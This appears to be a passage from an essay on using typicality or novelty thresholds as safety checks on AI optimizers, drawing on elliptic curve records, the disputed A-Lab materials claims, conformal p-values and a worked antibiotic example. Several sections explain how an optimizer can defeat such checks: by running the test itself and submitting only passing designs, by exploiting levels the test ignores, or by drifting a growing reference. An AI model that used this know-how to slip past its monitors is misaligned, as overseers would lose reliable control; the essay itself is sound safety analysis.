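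Even a new concept can go unnoticed at the level of individual proof steps, because most definitions are abbreviations. A proof about prime numbers could replace "prime" every time with "greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself", and it would be longer but use no new kind of step. The novelty is in what the theorem states and which steps the proof takes. If there were ten permitted moves at each of 100 steps, there would be 10^100 possible sequences. If Lean accepts one, that shows it is valid but not whether anyone has seen it before. As with the share trader, using familiar steps barely limits where the whole sequence can end.

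In 2026, AI systems set new records for elliptic curves. These are equations of the form

y² = x³ + Ax + B

Number theorists look for rational points, solutions in which x and y are both fractions. A line through two rational points usually meets the curve at a third, so a few points can generate infinitely many others. The rank of a curve is the number of independent points needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

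Noam Elkies of Harvard found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. He and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024, which SoylentNews's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* describes as a barrier that specialists were not sure anyone could break. According to Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026), a curve of rank at least 30 entered the list of records on August 20, 2026, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell found both curves using the company's model Claude.

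The claim is easy to check because the record comes with 31 independent rational points. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reproduces part of the prompt for the rank-30 curve. The prompt defined the rank and asked the model for five coefficients and 30 suitable points.

The method behind a record can be much older than the record. According to Spektrum, the 2024 curve was found by slicing through higher-dimensional objects, the same kind of search Elkies had used to find his 2006 curve. The 2024 curve is therefore novel when judged as a result but not when judged by its general method.

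| What is compared | Verdict on the rank-29 curve in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The form of the equation | Ordinary |
| The exact coefficients | New, but so are nearly all coefficients that long |
| The search technique | About 18 years old |
| The rank | Unprecedented |

A rule that allowed only known techniques would have permitted this search, but a limit to known ranks would have forbidden its result and both of the 2026 records, even though an elliptic curve of unusually high rank does no obvious harm.

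Matrix multiplication is a harder case because the answer contradicted what many researchers expected. The usual way to multiply two n by n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ operations, since each of the n² entries in the result requires n multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be split into four blocks, and each block split again in the same way, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 7 instead of 8. This lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

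Decades of further improvements brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released a proof that no method can do better. The method is one of hundreds of results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz surveys in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

The October method continued a long series of improvements, and someone who expected the exponent to be 2 could have seen it as another step toward 2. The theorem's lower bound, proved in November, overturned that expectation by showing that the series ends at 9/4. Each step of that proof still followed a familiar rule, as in any valid proof.

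At the level of practical computing, the discovery has changed almost nothing so far. If we ignore constant factors, multiplying two matrices with a million rows takes about 170 trillion operations with an exponent of 2.37 and about 32 trillion with 2.25. But the constant factors can be enormous, and Mowshowitz notes that nobody had yet found a case where the October method was faster in practice.

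Mathematicians' praise for such results doesn't always settle whether the methods are new. The October release also included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, about a month before the hypothesis itself was proved with AI. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought this partial result alone would have won a human a Fields Medal, because it ruled out zeros of the zeta function in a whole strip of the plane, where earlier results had covered only a region that kept getting thinner. He was judging how far the theorem goes beyond earlier ones, and that judgement would stand whether the proof introduced a new method or made unusually good use of old ones. We know that the technique behind the 2024 elliptic curve was old, but we can't tell from the exponent alone whether the matrix multiplication result used a new one.

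### When a new compound is an old one

Chemists can disagree about whether there is a new result at all because they disagree about the right level of description, whereas in mathematics everyone agrees on what the new result is.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The researchers took the targets from the Materials Project, a database that includes compounds predicted by computer, and chose ones missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue with about 200,000 entries.

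Robots at the A-Lab mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-ray diffraction. The arrangement of atoms in a crystal determines the angles at which diffraction peaks appear, so software can compare the measured peaks with those predicted for the target material. The A-Lab counted an attempt as a success if the target appeared to make up more than half of the product.

The supposed novelty was in the products, while the methods were deliberately conventional. A language model trained on published chemistry suggested up to five recipes for each target, based on how chemists had made similar materials. If these failed, another program proposed changes.

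Chemistry World reports that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised serious concerns about the analysis, and that Leslie Schoop of Princeton offered to work with him on a fuller one. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examined 43 compounds (the original 41 and two that had needed human help) and concluded that none was new.

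Their main argument concerned atomic disorder. MgTi₂NiO₆, for example, contains equal numbers of magnesium and nickel atoms. In the predicted crystal, the two metals occupy separate positions in a regular pattern. In a known material with the same composition, they are distributed randomly over the same positions. The predicted crystal therefore counts as new only if the comparison includes how the atoms are ordered as well as the composition.

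The A-Lab's measurements of this compound fitted the known, disordered material with a small impurity. The ordered and disordered versions produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, so the ordered one might have been present. But Leeman and colleagues argued that a claim of novelty needs evidence that the known material can't explain.

The data were clearer for some other compounds. The predicted, ordered version of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, which the measurements lacked. The product looked like a mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in a single crystal, which chemists had studied for years. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal the order lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's data started at 10 degrees.

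Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems in the 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes. Some had more than one.

| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the measurements very poorly | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the measurements differs from the prediction | 8 |
| There is no evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
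| The compound is correct, but other chemists had already reported it | 3 |

Only one of the 36 had none of these problems, and that one had also been reported before. Five of the compounds in the third row were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians knew and that people have lost and rediscovered several times since.

Much of this apparent novelty came from how the Materials Project describes crystals. Its calculations put a whole atom at each position, because they can't easily represent a position that is half magnesium and half nickel. A disordered material can therefore appear in the database only as one or more ordered versions. If the ICSD lists only the disordered version, a simple comparison of the two databases makes the ordered one look new.

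Ignoring order altogether would be a poor solution. Leeman and colleagues point out that order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound can be a real discovery. A description that includes order is right for some purposes, but it requires more detailed evidence.

Gerbrand Ceder, the A-Lab team's leader, accepted in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* that a person could analyze the X-ray data better than the A-Lab had, but maintained that the aim had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do. In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

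They also reanalyzed the measurements by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, and reclassified four others as inconclusive. This left 36 successes out of 57, or 63%. The number in Leeman and colleagues' table happens to be the same, but it refers to a different set of compounds. The corrected paper's title replaces "novel materials" with "inorganic materials".

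The two sides still seem far apart on how often the A-Lab succeeded, since Leeman and colleagues accepted only three of the 58 targets, or 5%. The gap comes partly from how they define the target. The corrected paper counts a partially disordered version as a success, while Leeman and colleagues treat it as a different material. The two sides also disagree about how well some of the measurements fit, and agreeing on a definition would not settle that.

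The disagreement about novelty is easier to resolve. All 36 compounds were new relative to the A-Lab's training data, but its critics found that none were new relative to everything chemists had published. The date of the comparison can also matter a lot. Other chemists reported the three compounds that Leeman and colleagues accepted as correctly made between 2021 and 2023. These compounds were therefore new relative to the copy of the ICSD that Google DeepMind, whose predictions the A-Lab also used, had taken earlier, but they were already known when the A-Lab paper came out.

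### The level on which harm depends

A result can be typical at one level of description and atypical at another. One argument for basing a safety rule on the familiar level is that a system could then make discoveries while staying within what people know. The 2024 elliptic curve seems to support this, because an old technique produced an unprecedented but harmless result.

Nearly any result is familiar at some level. The A-Lab's compounds contain known elements, and a proof in Lean contains known rules. A program that broke the encryption protecting bank transfers would consist of additions, multiplications and comparisons that computers perform all the time. If safe and dangerous results both pass a test, passing it is no evidence of safety. This is a milder version of the problem with choosing a reference set after seeing the outcome, which lets someone make any result typical of something.

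Familiar products can also be dangerous. Naples yellow has been used for thousands of years, but it contains lead and is unsafe to swallow. A system that made more of it would produce nothing new at the level of composition or structure, so a rule based only on novelty would not flag it.

The level of description that matters depends on the kind of harm. For lead poisoning, the elements in a compound matter far more than whether its atoms alternate regularly. For a magnet or an electronic component, the order of the atoms may decide whether the device works. A designer who knows how the harm would occur can choose the right level, but could then often test for the harm directly. Typicality was appealing because it might also catch dangers nobody had thought of, but for those the designer has to choose a level without knowing which one will matter.

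## Where to put the threshold

Once designers have chosen the levels of description, they have to decide how unusual an outcome may be at each one. A raw distance of 25 means little until we know how often ordinary outcomes score 25 or more, so the usual method is to replace the score with its rank among scores in the reference distribution.

### What a threshold guarantees

Suppose a laboratory has scored n past outcomes, giving higher scores to stranger ones. The conformal p-value of a new outcome is

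p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

If n is 999 and 30 past outcomes score at least as high as the new one, p is 31/1,000, or 3.1%. A rule that rejects outcomes with a p-value of 5% or less would reject this one.

If the new outcome is ordinary, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Since 50 of those places lead to rejection, the rule rejects 5% of ordinary outcomes. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that this guarantee holds whatever detector produced the scores, so the score could be a density, a distance or a ratio to a background distribution. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the rule would then reject only 5% of dangerous outcomes too.

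The threshold thus limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch what its designers fear. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the kinds of outliers that might appear.

With 999 reference cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, so a threshold of one in a million would never reject anything; that threshold needs at least 999,999 cases. The guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the reference sets a laboratory might have collected, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) emphasize in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. For a particular set of 999 cases, the true rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. For a set of 99, it could easily be 2% or 10%. Bates and colleagues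 offer adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds for most reference sets rather than only on average, but tests that use them miss more outliers.

The choice of threshold depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the reference cases and the new case would not change the probability of the data. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, but daily temperatures from January to June are not, because hot days are much more likely in June than in January.

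### Searching for a pass

An optimizer breaks this condition because it chooses the new case. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang et al., 2022) describes a protein engineer who trains a model on known proteins and then proposes a sequence that the model rates above all of them. The proposal depends on the known proteins, so it can't be swapped with one of them.

An optimizer's search can make the rule too strict or too lenient. Suppose an optimizer generates 100 ordinary candidates and submits the one with the highest reward. If reward rises with strangeness, it submits the strangest of the 100, which has a 99.4% chance of being among the strangest 5% of ordinary candidates. The rule then rejects almost everything the optimizer submits, although every candidate was ordinary.

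If the optimizer can run the test itself, it can submit only candidates that pass. The test rejects 99% of dangerous designs, so if the optimizer tries 1,000 of them, about ten will pass, and the chance that none does is about one in 23,000. The design it submits might have a p-value of 60%, but that would show only that the search had found a design that passes.

Fannjiang and colleagues restored a guarantee for the engineer by giving more weight to known proteins that resemble what the design algorithm tends to propose. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea, in principle, to any way of choosing data, though the general version requires going through every possible ordering of the cases. These corrections make the error bars trustworthy for predictions such as how well a protein will work, but they don't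 fix a typicality test. If the designers reweight the reference to match what the optimizer proposes, the test measures whether a proposal is typical of the optimizer.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a different fix, counting an outcome as exceptional if it is the only familiar-looking one with some special property that the optimizer wanted. This would catch the design that slipped through, but he notes that every planned event is special in one respect, that the system planned it.

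### Combining levels

With several levels, the designers also need a rule for combining the test results. Suppose they run ten independent tests, one per level, and each test fails 5% of ordinary outcomes. If they reject any outcome that fails at least one test, they reject about 40% of ordinary outcomes, because the chance of passing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they reject only outcomes that fail every test, they reject about one ordinary outcome in 10 trillion, but they also reject hardly any dangerous ones, because a dangerous outcome would have to look strange at all ten levels at once.

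Levels that describe the same outcome are rarely independent, and correlation brings the two rules closer together.

| Relation between the ten tests | Ordinary outcomes rejected if any failure counts | Rejected if all ten must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.00000000001% |
| Two independent tests, each repeated five times | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| One test repeated ten times | 5% | 5% |

The any-failure rule rejects at most 50% of ordinary outcomes, which happens if no ordinary outcome ever fails two tests. Designers who don't know the correlations can divide the 5% by ten and test each level at 0.5%. This keeps false alarms at or below 5% under any correlation, but it is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. If all ten tests are the same, the rule rejects only 0.5% of ordinary outcomes and misses more of the dangerous ones.

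Adding the scores together is simpler but can hide outliers. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two scores, where the outliers are high on one and equally low on the other, so the total looks ordinary. They therefore reject an input if any score fails, with thresholds corrected for unknown correlations. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, combining 11 scores from one image network caught 97% to 98% of unfamiliar pictures across four sets, while one popular single score caught 73% to 81%. Different layers of the network were good at catching different sets, so nobody could have picked the best layer without knowing which pictures were coming.

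In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) merge p-values from three layers of a medical language model. Two of their merging formulas are the smallest p-value times the number of tests, and twice the average p-value. Both limit false alarms however the p-values are correlated, while a majority vote has no such guarantee. But the choice between the two formulas can determine whether one very strange level is enough to reject an outcome. If four levels have p-values of 0.4%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the first formula gives 1.6% and rejects the outcome at a threshold of 5%, while the second gives 75% and accepts it.

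Ranking also makes levels with different units comparable. In *Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials*, Stoepker, Castro and Arias-Castro (2023) rank subjects separately on each measurement, then pool the ranks to detect whether a large group contains a few anomalous subjects. But their method assumes that a subject's measurements are independent, which would be a strong assumption about a molecule's structure and its effects.

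### The missing average man

A rule that requires an outcome to be close to average at every level can reject every outcome. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for average men among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten body measurements useful for designing clothes and counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of its mean. For most measurements, that range included roughly the middle 25% to 30% of the men. He then took the measurements one at a time, eliminating the men who were not average on each.

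The last column shows how many men would have remained if the measurements had been independent, calculated from the number of men Daniels counted as average on each one.

| After testing | Men remaining | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Trunk | 28 | 6 |
| Hips | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck | 6 | 0.7 |
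| Waist | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are correlated. A man of average height is likely to have arms and legs of roughly average length, so after five measurements, nearly five times as many men remained as independence would predict. Even so, when Daniels checked 100 other measurements of one of the last two men, he found only 62 in the middle 40% of the population.

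Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise with modern data and a slightly wider range. Three of 6,068 military personnel were within the range on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians were. The average of a mixed group can fit one part of it much worse than another. About a third of the military sample were women, but all three people who passed were men, and no woman got past the sixth measurement.

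These men were not anomalies, since being average in all ten respects would have been unusual, much as the gray image at the center of a Gaussian looks nothing like the samples. The problem was that each test accepted only a narrow range. If each had excluded only the most extreme 0.5% of men, at least 95% of them would have passed all ten. A safety rule that covers many levels needs similarly wide limits, which leave an optimizer more room at each level.

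### Moving the cut-off

The cut-off can also change what people conclude from the same data. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, scored papers from the journal *PLoS ONE* by their subject headings, the terms librarians use to index medical research. They measured the distance between each pair of headings using how often the two appear together, how similar their meanings are and how close they are in the official hierarchy. A pair counted as novel if it was among the 10% furthest apart, and a paper's score was its share of novel pairs.

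They compared 874 papers that experts had tagged as novel in some way with similar papers without such a tag, then repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 5% and 15%. The table shows where they reported a statistically significant link between a tag and a higher score.

| Experts' tag | Furthest 5% | Furthest 10% | Furthest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting hypothesis | yes | yes | yes |
| New drug target | yes | yes | yes |
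| New finding | yes | yes | no |
| Technical advance | yes | no | no |
| Any of the four | yes | no | no |

The score seems to match expert judgement for every kind of novelty at the 5% cut-off, but for only two kinds at 15%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stricter cut-offs match expert judgement better, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. For technical advances at 5%, the printed estimate is only about 1.5 times its standard error, which would not normally count as significant. Zhao and colleagues also matched the tagged papers with comparison papers five times and pooled the results, so each tagged paper appears five times and the estimates look more certain than they are. With the 10% cut-off, the average score was 0.138 for tagged papers and 0.135 for the others.

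A paper's score can depend on a pair whose novelty is very questionable. One of their examples of high novelty is a paper on measuring variation in medical images, in which four of the six pairs count as novel. One of the four is "Humans" with "Image Processing, Computer-Assisted", which seems like an ordinary combination.

Choosing the cut-off whose results best match the experts' judgments would also repeat the mistake of choosing a reference after seeing the outcome. The designers would need a new set of tagged papers to find out whether 5% works better.

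### Rules for a safety threshold

The simplest rule is to set one threshold at one level. This works best when a single known danger reliably shows up at that level, as when a factory checks the pressure in its boilers. The main objection is that an optimizer can still make an outcome arbitrarily strange at any other level.

Separate thresholds let designers be strict at the levels where harm would show and loose at those where the value lies. For a new medicine, they might allow almost any molecular structure but require familiar effects on healthy tissue. This suits discoveries that are conventional in most respects and unusual in a few, like the highly cited papers that Uzzi and colleagues found. The overall false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the thresholds, so designers can allot most of the false alarms they will tolerate to the dangerous levels. But they have to know which levels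 those are, and sometimes value and harm are on the same one. Many cancer drugs, for example, both treat and injure patients by killing human cells.

A third approach is to set the threshold by expected harm and ignore rarity. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy whose rate of harm is acceptable and a new policy trained for high reward. They combine the two by capping how much likelier the new policy can make any action:

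π_β(a) ∝ min(π_new(a), β π_safe(a))

As β increases, the combined policy shifts from nearly the safe policy to nearly the new one. The user states how much harm is tolerable, and the method finds β from the safe policy's record. It estimates the harm the combined policy would do by reweighting each past action by how much more likely that action is under the combined policy than under the safe one. As with a quantilizer, if no action becomes more than five times as likely, the rate of harm is at most five times the safe policy's. If the data show that the new policy mostly avoids the harmful actions, β can be larger.

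Prinster and colleagues start at the safe end of the range, raise β step by step and stop when the estimated risk first exceeds the limit. If they estimated the risk of many policies and took the boldest one that looked safe, they would favor policies whose risk they had underestimated. In a simulated task based on designing biological molecules, more than 80% of proposals soon became unusable without this control. Moderate control slightly improved the best design found, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. That moderate setting tolerated failure rates above 60%, which is acceptable when a failure wastes a simulation but far too high when it poisons someone.

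This rule works best when harm is frequent enough to measure and situations stay much the same. It handles rare catastrophes poorly because it assumes the next action could be the worst possible, so even with no harm on record it needs about a million past actions to certify a risk of one in a million. It also controls average harm across situations, which provides little reassurance about any one of them.

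On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes flagging unusual steps for a person to check. The system could still suggest making a burrito with a nanomachine if every familiar method had worse side effects, but the user would see that step before it happened. Flagging keeps open options that a fixed threshold would rule out, and it is most useful when unusual steps are few and a reviewer can understand them. Yudkowsky accepts that it has the usual problems of asking users to check things. A reviewer may not understand the step, or may approve it out of habit.

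The choice of threshold depends partly on how many steps it would flag. Suppose a plan has 990 ordinary steps and 10 strange ones. A 5% threshold would flag about 50 ordinary steps, and the reviewer would soon stop reading carefully. A 1% threshold would flag about 10 ordinary steps, so about half the flags would be false even if the test caught every strange step. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard procedure, which adjusts the threshold to the number of small p-values, can limit the expected share of flags that are false. Their proof assumes independent cases, but the steps of a plan depend on one another.

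### How a growing reference drifts

The last option is to add results to the reference as people accept them. A fixed reference goes out of date, as the changes in professional Go showed. Updating works best when someone independently checks each result before adding it. The main objection is that many small changes to the reference can add up to a large one.

Suppose the reference contains 100 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rule accepts anything up to two standard deviations above the mean. An optimizer always proposes an outcome exactly at the limit. The designers add each one to the reference and recalculate the mean and standard deviation.

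| Outcomes accepted | Limit, in original standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 7.9 |

The first acceptance raises the limit by only about 0.05, and every later proposal is also just within the current limit. After 100 acceptances, the rule allows an outcome that would have been practically impossible under the original reference. The limit rises faster than the mean because the extreme outcomes also increase the spread.

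A rule based on the nearest accepted example also drifts. Suppose a molecule has 20 structural features, and the rule accepts any molecule that differs from an accepted one in a single feature. After 20 acceptances, a molecule can differ from the original in all 20 features.

Conformal p-values don't drift this way if the designers keep the original score and never discard old cases. With 999 reference scores and a threshold of 5%, a new outcome needs at least 50 scores as high as its own to pass. Accepted outcomes can't add to the scores above the original limit, and the number required only grows as the reference does, so the rule never accepts an outcome it would have rejected at the start. It also gets stricter, because ordinary outcomes that happen to fail never join the reference. After 1,000 more ordinary acceptances, added one at a time, it would reject about 8% of ordinary outcomes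 instead of 5%.

A compromise is to update the reference but limit the total distance from the original, for example with a KL budget for the agent's whole lifetime. The designers would then have to decide when a real advance justified a larger budget.

### An antibiotic and its toxic variant

Suppose a system proposes an antibiotic with a structure unlike any known antibiotic's. But chemists could make it by routine steps, and it kills bacteria in a familiar way without disturbing human cells. The system also considers a variant with one extra group of atoms that damages the liver. The p-values below are invented and assume 999 reference cases at each level.

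| Level | Reference | Antibiotic | Toxic variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | known antibiotics | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Synthesis | published laboratory procedures | 60% | 60% |
| Effect on bacteria | cultures treated with known antibiotics | 45% | 40% |
| Effect on human liver cells | cells treated with approved medicines | 30% | 0.4% |

For the separate thresholds, suppose the designers reject p-values of 0.1% or less for structure, 5% or less for synthesis, 1% or less for bacteria and 20% or less for liver cells. For the rule based on harm, suppose they tolerate a one in 1,000 risk of serious injury per patient, and correctly estimate that risk at one in 5,000 for the antibiotic and one in 50 for the variant.

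| Rule | Antibiotic | Toxic variant |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only, at 5% | rejects | rejects |
| Synthesis only, at 5% | admits | admits |
| Liver cells only, at 5% | admits | rejects |
| Reject if any of the four fails at 5% | rejects | rejects |
| Reject only if all four fail at 5% | admits | admits |
| Twice the average p-value, at 5% | admits | admits |
| Separate thresholds | admits | rejects |
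| Expected harm | admits | rejects |
| Flag any failure at 5% for review | one flag | two flags |
| Structure only, with a growing reference | admits eventually | admits eventually |

The any-failure rule would still reject the antibiotic if the 5% were divided among the four levels, because 0.2% is below the resulting threshold of 1.25% per level. The growing reference admits both molecules once the laboratory has accepted enough intermediate structures. With flagging, the result depends on whether the reviewer recognizes that the second flag matters far more than the first.

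The three rules that separate the molecules all use information about the liver or about injuries to patients. The separate thresholds could also reject up to 26% of ordinary candidates, mostly because of the strict limit on liver cells.

Suppose a second variant doesn't harm the liver but damages hearing, as some existing antibiotics do. None of the four levels records hearing, so this variant could have the same p-values as the good antibiotic and pass the same typicality tests. The rule based on harm would catch it only if someone had measured hearing, and a reviewer would catch it only if they thought to ask about hearing. If the variant also killed bacteria slightly better, an optimizer would choose it over the safe one.
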